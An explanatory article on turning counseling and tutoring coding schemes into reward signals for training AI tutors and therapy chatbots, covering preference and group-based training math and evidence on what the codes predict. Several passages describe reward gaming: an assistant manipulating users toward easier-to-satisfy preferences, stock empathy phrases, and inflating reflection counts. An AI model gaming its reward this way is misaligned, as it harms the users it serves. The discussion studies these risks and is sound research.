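# Pedagogy and counseling rubrics as rewards for training AI tutors and therapy chatbots

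## How a tutor's or counselor's message is scored and trained on

Researchers have long judged tutors and counselors by coding what they say. A rater marks whether the tutor in a recorded session gave away the answer or drew it out of the student, or whether the counselor restated a client's worry or argued with it. Some of these coding schemes are now standard, such as the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), which covers a counseling style that helps clients voice their own reasons for change. Since about 2021, researchers have also used such codes and rating scales to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They score a message or session against written criteria of good practice and use the score as a *rubric reward* in training, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

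Ordinary training, however, encourages chatbots to give students the answer. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, sorted 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students in a university AI course by how much of the work each reply did for the student. More than 95 percent counted as explaining or solving. Some of that may reflect what the students asked for, but Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, point to two causes in how the models are trained. The text that models first learn from contains many questions followed directly by answers. Developers then tune the models on people's judgments of single replies, and a reply that holds something back looks unhelpful to a rater who can't see the rest of the conversation.

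Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested a remedy for that second problem outside tutoring. They let a simulated user answer the model's question and ranked the replies by how the exchange turned out. Models trained on these rankings did 4 to 5 percent better on a standard accuracy measure for factual questions, many of them ambiguous, than models trained on the usual rankings, which judge the reply alone. So part of the bias toward answering comes from raters judging a reply without seeing the rest of the conversation.

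### Scoring one message

Suppose a student solves 3x + 5 = 20 and gets x = 25/3 instead of x = 5. The student evidently added 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, which gave 3x = 25. A tutor's message could state that x = 5 or ask the student what they did with the 5.

In reinforcement learning, the tutor model is called the *policy*. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next message and samples one. The *reward* is a number assigned to that message. It usually comes from a *judge*, a second language model that scores the message using a rubric. Here is a small rubric with three yes-or-no items, applied to the two messages.

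| Tutor message | Accuracy | Withholding | Useful hint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that x = 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Asks what the student did with the 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

These items come from a longer list in Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, whose rubric also covers progress, error identification and encouragement. For a counselor the items would be different (did the reply reflect what the client said, did it avoid confrontation), but the arithmetic would be the same. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as a weighted average:

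$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the message meets item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. Someone has to choose the weights, and their choice reflects what they think matters in tutoring. The table uses equal weights. Tripling the weight on accuracy raises the bare answer's score from 0.33 to 0.6. A rubric with accuracy alone would score both messages 1, leaving no difference in reward for training to use.

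Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and return one overall score, although this doesn't show how each item affected the score. This method worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, who trained models on medical and scientific questions and found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle. Scarlatos and colleagues also got slightly better results from an overall 1-to-10 score than from averaging the items, possibly because the judge could decide which items mattered at that point in the dialogue.

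### Training on a preference pair

The two scores produce a *preference pair*, which is two replies to the same context with one marked as better. Scarlatos and colleagues form a pair only if the scores differ by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that scoring noise isn't mistaken for a preference. The gap here is 0.67. A stricter judge might not count the question as a useful hint, which would shrink the gap to 0.33 but leave the order unchanged. Once the pair is formed, training ignores the size of the gap, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

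The older way to train on such pairs has two stages. Developers fit a reward model that predicts which reply people prefer, then adjust the policy to earn a high predicted reward. They also charge the policy for drifting away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy from before this stage, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. If a policy $\pi$ has the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, its probabilities already reveal the reward behind it:

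$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In this equation $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply to the same conversation, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. A standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, needs only that difference to give the probability that a rater prefers one reply. Putting the two together gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training pushes down:

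$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $y_w$ is the preferred message (the question about the 5) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the bare answer).
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and the ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much likelier a message has become than it was under the reference model. The loss compares this ratio for the question with the ratio for the bare answer.
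- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here that is the probability that the question beats the bare answer.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the bare answer, the loss falls to 0.41 with $\beta$ at 0.5, which Scarlatos and colleagues describe as a common value. With their own setting of 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, so the policy has to move much further from the reference model to reach the same loss. They chose the low value for that reason. Their reference model was a small model already trained to imitate tutor messages from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

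Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a pair changes the policy most when the policy ranks its two messages in the wrong order, and less as the ranking is corrected. They found that models could degenerate without this weighting. The loss does not guarantee that the good message becomes more common. It depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it also falls if both messages become rarer but the bare answer becomes rarer by a larger factor.

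### Training on a group of dialogues

A pair of messages doesn't show what the student did next, so training on that requires the tutor model to hold a conversation, usually with a *simulated student*, a language model that plays the learner. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) ran eight complete dialogues for each math problem and compared them using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Unlike direct preference optimization (DPO) on a stored set of pairs, this trains the tutor on conversations its current version has just produced, including its current mistakes.

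Take four dialogues about 3x + 5 = 20, with an invented scoring rule: half a point if the student can solve the equation afterwards, and half a point if the tutor never gave the answer away. In the first dialogue the tutor asks good questions and the student gets there, for a score of 1. In the second the tutor states x = 5 and the student repeats it, for 0.5. In the third the tutor only asks questions and the student stays stuck, also for 0.5. In the fourth the tutor gives the answer in so muddled a way that the student still gets it wrong, for 0. GRPO converts each score into an *advantage*, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

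$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, so the standard deviation is 0.354. Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This follows the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared distances by dividing their sum by the group size. Dividing the sum by one less than the group size changes the nonzero advantages to ±1.22, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate.

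Training then raises the probability of every word the tutor produced in the first dialogue and lowers it for every word the tutor produced in the fourth. The student's words are left out because the tutor didn't write them. A cap limits the effect of any one update, and a penalty again keeps the policy close to a reference model. The second and third dialogues have no effect in either direction, although one tutor gave away the answer and the other gave the student too little help, two failures that a single score can't distinguish.

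Dividing by the standard deviation can make small score differences count as much as large ones. Four dialogues with scores of 0.52, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.48 would get exactly the same advantages as the four above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method gives extra weight to problems on which the attempts hardly differ. Differences between right and wrong math answers are at least real, but small differences in a judge's tutoring scores can be noise, which then affects training as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

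### Who scores, what gets the score, and when

Every reward in this field combines three decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is who or what supplies the score. A video game has a built-in score, but a conversation doesn't, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the reward has to come from human judgment or a learned proxy for it. In tutoring and counseling, that can mean the user's approval, an expert coding scheme applied by a judge, or a measured outcome, such as a test after the lesson. Suppose a tutor tells a student that the solution to 3x + 5 = 20 is x = 5. A student who wants to finish the homework may well approve, but a judge using the expert scheme would mark the message down. The test result depends on the question. If the test repeats the same equation while the student can still see the dialogue, stating the answer looks like excellent teaching.

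The second decision is whether to score each message or the whole conversation. A *turn-level reward* scores a single tutor or counselor message, while a *conversation-level reward* scores a whole dialogue and gives that same score to each of the model's messages in it. Either type can measure process (how the tutor acted) or outcome (what the student could do as a result), and all four combinations exist.

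| | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One message | A judge's rubric score (Scarlatos and colleagues) | Predicted chance that the student's next reply is correct (Scarlatos and colleagues) |
| Whole conversation | Judges accept or reject the full dialogue (Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues) | Rate at which the student solves a problem afterwards (Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues; Macina and colleagues) |

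The best-known comparison of process and outcome feedback comes from models that solve school math problems rather than tutor. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that a model rewarded only for correct final answers got 23.5 percent of problems wrong, compared with 22.3 percent for a model that imitated human solutions step by step. But among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8 percent of the first model's contained a bad step, compared with 11.4 percent of the second's. The raters disagreed a good deal about what counted as a bad step, so the size of that gap is rough.

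Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to diverge more outside math, where bad conduct can produce a good-looking result. Their example is an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction, which could score well by nudging users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people score each action on its own merits, later changes in the user don't add to that action's reward, so training gives the assistant no incentive to cause them. This is a serious argument for turn-level process rewards in counseling, where the purpose of the conversation is to change the client.

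The third decision is when to give the score. Macina and colleagues give their tutor no reward until the dialogue is over. The simulated student then tries a new variant of the problem (4x + 7 = 31, say) sixteen times, and the reward comes from the *learning gain*, the rise in its success rate from before the dialogue to after it. A score given this late is hard to trace to the messages that caused it. If the tutor in the fourth dialogue above had opened with a good question about the 5 before blurting out a muddled answer, the question would get −1.41 too. Such errors tend to average out over many dialogues, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) notes that credit can be slow to reach early steps this way.

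*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals to score each message in an emotional-support conversation. A judge tracks how far a simulated user is from having their needs for empathy met, and the first signal is how much the message reduces that distance. The second adds up the progress from that turn onward, so a message that helps three turns later still gets credit. On EMPA, a test of long supportive conversations, this training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 68.9 to 84.2, while GRPO with one score per dialogue reached 73.6. However, the training environment was also based on EMPA, and on two other tests of emotional intelligence the lead over GRPO was only about one point.

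Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of AI tutoring, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, that the trade-off between frequent scores and delayed outcomes persists. Frequent scores are easy for a model to learn from but also easy to game. Delayed outcomes reflect student learning more closely, but they are noisy and only as good as the simulated student.

A rubric reward avoids the delay by relying on experts' guesses about what will help. The question about the 5 gets a high score before anyone knows whether it helped, because experts expect questions like it to help. *MONA* (2025) turns the same idea into a general training method in which the model optimizes only for the next step, and an overseer adds approval for steps that seem likely to help later. Because the reward doesn't measure the student's actual learning, a tutor trained on the rubric alone can teach only as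 well as the rubric's items predict learning.

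## How experts coded counseling and tutoring before 2021, and what the codes predict

Most of the criteria that researchers now use as rewards were first developed to assess human counselors and tutors. A trial of a counseling method needs evidence that its counselors used the method, and trainees need feedback on what to improve. Researchers have also compared the scores with how clients and students did afterwards, which is a starting point for judging how much a higher score matters.

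### Coding a motivational interview

Motivational interviewing (MI) suits people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* explains its central hypothesis, that people find their own words especially persuasive. The counselor therefore tries to draw out *change talk*, the client's statements in favor of changing, and avoids dwelling on *sustain talk*, statements in favor of staying the same.

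Two manuals from the University of New Mexico provide codes for motivational interviewing. Coders use the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), which dates from 1997, to label the speech of both counselor and client. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) divides the counselor's speech into 15 main categories. The shorter *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (MITI; Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) has ten codes, covers only the counselor, and recommends scoring a random 20-minute segment of a session. Coders give each *utterance* (a complete thought) at most one code, and count each code only once per *volley* (everything the counselor says before the client speaks again).

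Suppose a client says that a few drinks in the evening help with stress and that mornings at work have been rough. The table codes an invented counselor's replies. After the first volley, the client mentions having once stopped drinking for a month, and after the second, the client doubts that stopping would work again.

| Volley | Counselor's words | MITI code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Drinking helps you unwind, and you're starting to worry about what it does to your work." | Complex reflection | Adds a worry the client hasn't voiced |
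| 1 | "What you do about it is up to you." | Emphasizing autonomy | Leaves the decision with the client |
| 1 | "Have you ever cut down before? For how long?" | Question | Two questions in one volley count once |
| 2 | "You stuck with it for a whole month. That took determination." | Affirm | Praises a specific effort |
| 2 | "You need to do that again." | Persuade | Pushes a solution without permission |
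| 3 | "You don't think it would work this time." | Simple reflection | Restates what the client said |

The passage has two reflections and one question, for a reflection-to-question ratio of 2:1. One of the two reflections is complex, so the share of complex reflections is 50 percent.

Counts like these miss a lot, so coders also rate the whole segment from 1 to 5 on four scales. The technical score is the average of "cultivating change talk" and "softening sustain talk", and the relational score is the average of "partnership" and "empathy". Moyers and colleagues suggest the following thresholds, based on expert opinion and without validity data to support them.

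| Measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical score | 3 | 4 |
| Share of complex reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1:1 | 2:1 |

The invented passage reaches "good" on both of its counts, even though the counselor told the client what to do. That remark does lower another common measure, the share of MI-consistent statements, which comes from the MISC:

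$$\%\text{MIC} = \frac{\text{MI-consistent}}{\text{MI-consistent} + \text{MI-inconsistent}}$$

Reflections, affirmations, open questions and reminders of the client's freedom to choose are MI-consistent. Orders, warnings, confrontation and unrequested advice are MI-inconsistent. Closed questions, which ask for a yes or no or a specific fact, count as neither. The passage has four consistent utterances and one inconsistent one, so its MI-consistent share is 80 percent. Deleting "You need to do that again" would raise the share to 100 percent but would not change the other two figures.

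The figures also depend on borderline judgments. A coder who can't decide whether the first reflection adds enough meaning has to code it as simple, which would cut the passage's share of complex reflections from 50 percent to zero. One such decision matters less in a full 20-minute segment than in a reward for a single message, where there are no other utterances to average it with.

*MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports the same measures for human counseling sessions of high and low quality. Counselors in the high-quality sessions made 1.28 reflections per question, compared with 0.34 in the low-quality ones. The share of complex reflections was 51 percent compared with 14 percent, and the share of MI-consistent statements was 82 percent compared with about 40 percent. So the codes separate sessions that experts consider good from those they consider bad, though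 this doesn't show that the clients changed. Even the good sessions fall well short of two reflections per question, so a model rewarded for reaching that ratio would reflect more, relative to its questions, than counselors do in a typical good session.

Moyers and colleagues also limited when praise counts as an affirmation. "You did great!" gets no code because it isn't specific. After two or three affirmations in a conversation, coders typically stop counting further ones, since counselors can overuse them. A language-model judge that sees one message at a time can't apply that limit. Coders also listen for tone of voice, which a text chat lacks, because the same words can be a reflection or a confrontation depending on how the counselor says them.

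The MITI also needs a specific change goal. Moyers and colleagues consider it of limited value when the client is making a decision and the counselor wants to stay neutral. A counselor who is right to stay neutral can then score low. Someone talking to a chatbot about grief has no target behavior, so a reward based on the full MITI would suit that conversation poorly.

### Rating cognitive behavioral therapy

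Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is more structured. Therapist and client set an agenda, examine the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going, and agree on exercises to try between sessions. The standard instrument for rating CBT sessions is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. It has 11 items: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, pacing, guided discovery, focus on key thoughts and behaviors, strategy for change, use of CBT techniques, and homework. A trained rater scores each item for the whole session from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), where 3 is satisfactory.

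These are judgments of skill rather than counts, and raters often disagree about them. Huang and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.59, out of a maximum of 1, from the original 1986 study of the scale. They also had two licensed practitioners score short sessions in which language models played both therapist and patient. The two practitioners' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for homework. It was only 0.35 for the use of CBT techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery, the skill of leading clients to their own conclusions through questions, which is harder to observe than whether a therapist set homework.

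Noise in a score weakens its correlation with anything else. If the true correlation between skill and outcome were 0.30, the correlation measured using a skill scale with a reliability of 0.59 would be about 0.23, even if the outcome were measured perfectly.

### Coding tutors' moves

No tutoring instrument is quite as well established as the MITI or the CTRS. Researchers have instead used various lists of tutor moves, such as explaining, hinting, asking, giving feedback and prompting the student to say more, and studied how the moves fit together. Graesser, Person and Magliano described a common five-step pattern in which the tutor asks a question, the student answers, the tutor gives brief feedback, the two improve the answer together, and the tutor checks that the student understands.

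It matters a lot whether the tutor or the student does the work of improving the answer. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) call this dimension *interactivity* in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* It is low when the tutor basically lectures and high when the tutor tries to draw most of the explanation out of the student. In their example, a student asks why the heart goes "lub, dub," and the tutor could either explain the chambers of the heart or ask how many there are. A tutor who lectured would assume the student knows what a chamber is, but asking can reveal that the student doesn't.

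Koedinger and Aleven named the underlying problem the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. Help can save a student from a fruitless half hour, but it can also do the thinking that the student needed to do. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from a learning research center, proposes breaking assistance into measurable dimensions and finding the best level for a given goal and state of the student's knowledge, rather than favoring more or less help in general. A rubric that gives a point for withholding the answer gives the same point whether the student is one step from the solution or completely lost.

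### Therapists' scores and clients' outcomes

Studies of therapy usually divide fidelity into *adherence* and *competence*. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) defines adherence as how accurately a therapist carries out the elements of a treatment, and competence as how skillfully. Most studies report a correlation, *r*, between adherence or competence scores and the client's improvement. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in outcomes associated with variation in scores, so an *r* of 0.30 corresponds to 9 percent.

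Across psychotherapies, therapists' adherence and competence correlate very weakly with outcome. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites meta-analyses in which one estimate of the correlation between competence and outcome was 0.17, which explains about 3 percent of the differences in outcome. Other estimates were 0.03 to 0.07 and not statistically significant. *The D\*Phase-study* cites a meta-analysis covering many disorders in which neither adherence nor competence had a significant general effect. For children and adolescents, Collyer and colleagues found a significant effect of adherence, but *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* puts the effect size at 0.096 and calculates that adherence explains less than 1 percent of the differences in outcome.

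Competence appears to predict outcome better in CBT. A meta-analysis of CBT studies, also cited in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, found that competence correlated with outcome at 0.38 for depression and 0.24 for a mix of disorders, which is about 14 and 6 percent of the variance in outcome. This is the best support from human practice for rewarding a model's CBT skills, though it applies mainly to depression. The evidence is weaker for adherence, which is what a reward measures if it only checks whether the therapist used the prescribed techniques.

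MI allows a more detailed test, because its theory predicts a chain. MI-consistent counseling should produce change talk, and change talk should lead to changed behavior. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings of the 14th annual conference of INEBRIA*, describe a meta-analysis of 36 studies with 3,025 participants that tested this "technical" hypothesis. It also tested a "relational" one, about the counselor's empathy and collaborative spirit. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, later scored AI counselors along the same two lines. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarizes what appears to be the same meta-analysis, giving the sizes in words:

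| Link tested | Result |
|---|---|
| More MI-consistent statements and more change talk | Large positive association |
| More MI-consistent statements and more sustain talk | Medium to large positive association, contrary to the theory |
| Higher share of MI-consistent statements and higher share of change talk | Small positive association |
| More change talk and behavior change | No evidence of a link |
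| Higher share of change talk and behavior change | Positive association |
| More sustain talk and worse outcomes | Small association |
| Relational hypothesis | No supporting evidence |

The large associations at the top may partly reflect session length, since longer sessions contain more of every coded behavior. Measuring behaviors as shares rather than totals removes that effect, and the association between what counselors do and what clients say becomes small. This is a reason to reward shares rather than totals, but also to expect only modest results from either.

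Sustain talk predicts outcomes more consistently than change talk. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reached that conclusion from a trial of counseling for harmful drinking in Goa, India. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a similar result from 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents. The adolescents rarely said that they didn't want to change or couldn't, but such statements strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. If that pattern holds, a counselor would do more good by not provoking arguments for drinking than by drawing out arguments against it. The MITI rates both skills but weights them equally in the technical score.

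### What a weak correlation can mean

A code may fail to predict outcomes because it groups together statements that predict different things. Miller and colleagues report that average levels of change talk, as the first version of the MISC defined it, "rather consistently failed to predict behavior change." That definition combined wishes, reasons, needs, statements of ability and commitments. When the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein separated them, only commitment language predicted behavior directly, and it did so most strongly toward the end of the session. The other kinds predicted later commitment. Commitment language may not predict behavior in every group, however, since it had no association with outcomes among the homeless adolescents.

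Counselor codes can have the same defect. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* examined what patients with schizophrenia said right after each therapist statement in 66 sessions. Reflections about taking medication tended to bring out change talk, and reflections about not taking it brought out sustain talk. After questions about not taking it, patients replied with sustain talk 58 percent of the time and change talk 8 percent of the time. The MITI counts both kinds of reflection the same way and leaves the distinction to its global ratings. A model rewarded only for its number of reflections would therefore get the same reward whether they steered a client toward change or away from it.

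A narrow range of scores can also hide a real effect. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that most therapists pass a competence threshold after training, so a study of trained therapists compares mostly competent people. If training halves the spread of skill, a correlation of 0.30 between skill and outcomes shrinks to about 0.16, even though skill affects outcomes as much as before. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study that fits this explanation. The study found that outcomes did not rise steadily with CBT competence, but the top tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the bottom tenth had the worst.

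Finally, therapists may adapt to their clients. An easy client might improve by 6 points without any reflections, and a hard client by 2. If every ten reflections add a point, a therapist who makes 10 reflections with the easy client and 50 with the hard one will see both improve by 7 points. A researcher comparing the two would find no link between reflections and outcomes, although the reflections helped both clients.

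The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A talkative, motivated client makes it easy to listen well and would probably have improved anyway, so high listening scores can correlate with good outcomes even if the listening didn't cause them. Researchers can reduce this problem by having every therapist role-play with the same standardized patient. Simulated clients offer the same control in AI training, since each version of a model can talk to an identical client.

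### Experiments with telling and prompting

Tutoring research has less of this uncertainty because experimenters deliberately changed how tutors behaved. VanLehn and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared interactive tutoring with less interactive teaching. Only a few of these experiments rigorously controlled for the content each group covered, which matters because a tutor who asks questions may also teach more.

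Tutored students usually did better than students who only read a text or watched a lecture, but usually did about as well as students who also solved problems or answered questions. Evens and Michael ran two experiments on teaching students to predict how medical events affect the heart and circulation. In one, students with expert human tutors did better than students who read a textbook with the same content. In the other, two computer programs both had students make predictions and told them which were wrong. One program then printed an explanation, while the other drew one out through dialogue, and the students' results did not differ significantly. Much of the benefit of a tutor's questions may therefore come from making students do something, which a good exercise can also achieve.

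VanLehn and colleagues then ran seven experiments on physics tutoring, comparing human and computer tutors with written lessons on the same content. Beginners who studied material written for more advanced students learned more from dialogue than from reading, with large effect sizes. When the material matched the students' level, dialogue was not reliably better. This fits the view that the right amount of help depends on what the student already knows, and it counts against any reward that always favors questions over explanations.

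One study in the review comes close to testing what happens when a tutor aims for a higher score. In 2001, Chi and colleagues found that students who took a greater part in a tutoring dialogue did better on the test afterwards. They then trained the tutors to explain less and to use open prompts that gave nothing away. Students participated more, and now did most of the talking instead of the tutors, but they learned no more than students whose tutors had taught in their own way.

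Reinforcement learning goes further than this kind of training. Chi's tutors were still trying to teach, while reinforcement learning favors whatever wording scores well, including wording that no human counselor or tutor would use. In the coded passage about drinking, for example, a counselor could raise the reflection-to-question ratio without limit by never asking anything. Correlations from ordinary sessions can't show how clients would respond to that, because counselors rarely do it.

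The possible explanations for a weak correlation also lead to different predictions about training. If the code doesn't measure what helps clients, training will raise the score without helping them. If the human scores covered too narrow a range, training could help a poor model a great deal until it reaches ordinary competence, and perhaps little after that. If therapists were adapting to harder clients, the skill is knowing when to use a technique, and a model won't learn that from a reward that scores the technique the same with every client.

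## The first rewards from counseling codes, 2021 to early 2024

One of the earliest counseling rewards came from online peer support, where ordinary users reply rather than therapists. On TalkLife, a large platform where people post about their mental health, few replies show much empathy. In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a model called PARTNER to suggest edits to these replies. PARTNER could insert a sentence, replace one or stop. For example, one user feared they had lost their only two best friends, and someone replied, "What happened between you two?" PARTNER added "That's awful" before the question and "What caused you to break?" after it.

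The reward was the edited reply's empathy score minus the original's. The scores used a scale from the year before, which gives a reply 0 to 2 points each for expressing warmth, showing an understanding of the person's experience, and asking about it, for a total of 0 to 6. A classifier with an accuracy of about 80 percent applied the scale.

With this reward alone, a model could add "That must have been really hard for you" to every reply on the platform. Sharma and colleagues therefore added three more rewards and combined all four in a weighted sum:

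- **Fluency** is the average probability (a geometric mean) that a general language model gives to each word of the reply. It is the inverse of *perplexity*, a standard measure of how surprising a text is.
- **Coherence** measures how well a new sentence fits the rest of the reply.
- **Mutual information** measures how well the post predicts the reply and the reply predicts the post. A sentence that would suit any post gives little clue to which post it answers, so it scores low.

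Sharma and colleagues first trained PARTNER by imitation, deleting highly empathetic sentences from existing replies and training the model to put them back. They then used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, to make an edit more likely if its reward was above the average of the previous 100 rewards and less likely if it was below. Imitation alone raised empathy by 0.75 points, and the full training raised it by 1.64.

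The same classifier supplied both the reward and these results, so part of the gain could come from wording that the classifier happens to score highly. In a separate check, six graduate students in clinical psychology preferred PARTNER's replies for empathy over those of every other system tested, but they preferred rewrites by people with clinical training 80 to 90 percent of the time.

MIME, an earlier empathetic chatbot, gained 1.21 points on the same empathy scale while giving similar replies to most posts. The mutual-information reward may not have protected PARTNER from such generic replies. Without that reward, the replies were slightly more varied, and the gain in empathy was only 0.03 points smaller.

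### A scorer for reflections

"That's awful" expresses warmth but doesn't reflect anything the person said, so scoring motivational interviewing required a different model. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2022) built one in *PAIR* to give counseling students feedback. They collected 318 client statements about matters such as smoking and weight. For each statement, experts wrote two complex reflections, one simple reflection and two replies that weren't reflections. Crowdworkers without counseling training added three more non-reflections by giving advice.

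The scorer reads a client statement and a reply and returns a number $s$ between 0 and 1. Instead of assigning each type of reply a correct score, Min and colleagues trained the scorer to put the types in order, with a minimum gap $\mu$ between neighboring types:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} = \max\{0,\ \mu - (s_{\text{CR}} - s_{\text{SR}})\} + \max\{0,\ \mu - (s_{\text{SR}} - s_{\text{NR}})\} + \max\{0,\ 2\mu - (s_{\text{CR}} - s_{\text{NR}})\}$$

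CR, SR and NR stand for complex, simple and non-reflection. Each term is zero once the gap between the two scores it compares is wide enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Assessing Counselor Reflections*, a later paper by Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, gives an example in which a client asks whether the counselor has any idea how hard it is to quit cocaine. The trained scorer gave the complex reflection 0.82, the simple one 0.77 and a piece of advice 0.11. If $\mu$ were 0.3, the only penalty would be 0.25, for the narrow gap between the two reflections. The scorer typically separates reflections from advice much better than it separates complex reflections from simple ones.

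Worse, an early version of the scorer tended to ignore the client's statement, so it could give a high score to a well-formed reflection of something the client had never said. Min and colleagues therefore trained the scorer to treat reflections written for other clients as non-reflections. On a test set that included such mismatched replies, the correlation between scores and true labels rose from 0.51 to 0.74. On the scorer's original task, which was scoring replies that did match, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.72.

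Thirty graduate students used the scorer in a counseling course in early 2022, and an instructor labeled 2,999 of their replies. The scorer correctly classified 92 percent of the complex reflections but only 54 of the 79 non-reflections. It classified 24 of the others as simple reflections and one as a complex reflection. Such errors are tolerable in homework because students are trying to reflect anyway. They are a bigger problem in a reward because training would make the misjudged replies more common.

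The same group next used the scorer to guide rewriting, though not yet as a reward. *VERVE* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2023) took a trainee's reply, blanked out the words that made it sound like advice or a question, and had a model fill the gaps. If the result still scored too low, it blanked out more words and tried again. Two professional coaches compared 46 of the rewrites with reflections written by experts. They preferred the expert's version 54 percent of the time and VERVE's 37 percent, and rated the rest as ties.

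Min and colleagues also reported that the scorer was better at detecting "reflection-sounding" language than good reflections, and often gave high scores to incoherent or factually wrong replies. Their later tests seem to contradict this, since adding a stock opening such as "it sounds like" to a poor reply left the score low in 97 percent of cases. But those tests did not include fluent reflections that get the client's situation wrong, a mistake language models often make.

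### DynaOpt: three rewards and shifting weights

In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (2024), Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues turned the scorer into a reward for training a small language model, T5-base, to write reflections from scratch. They combined the 2,544 exchanges from PAIR with 1,184 from Reddit and the advice site CounselChat, and used half for training, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing. Each exchange consists of one client statement and one reply.

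The model was trained with three rewards: the PAIR reflection score, fluency measured as inverse perplexity, and coherence. The coherence reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish real exchanges from randomly matched ones.

Training used a method called self-critical sequence training. For each client statement $c$, the model writes $k$ replies (ten in this study), and each reply's total reward $R_j$ is compared with the group's average $\bar R$:

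$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (\bar R - R_j)\,\log p_\theta(y_j \mid c) + \beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

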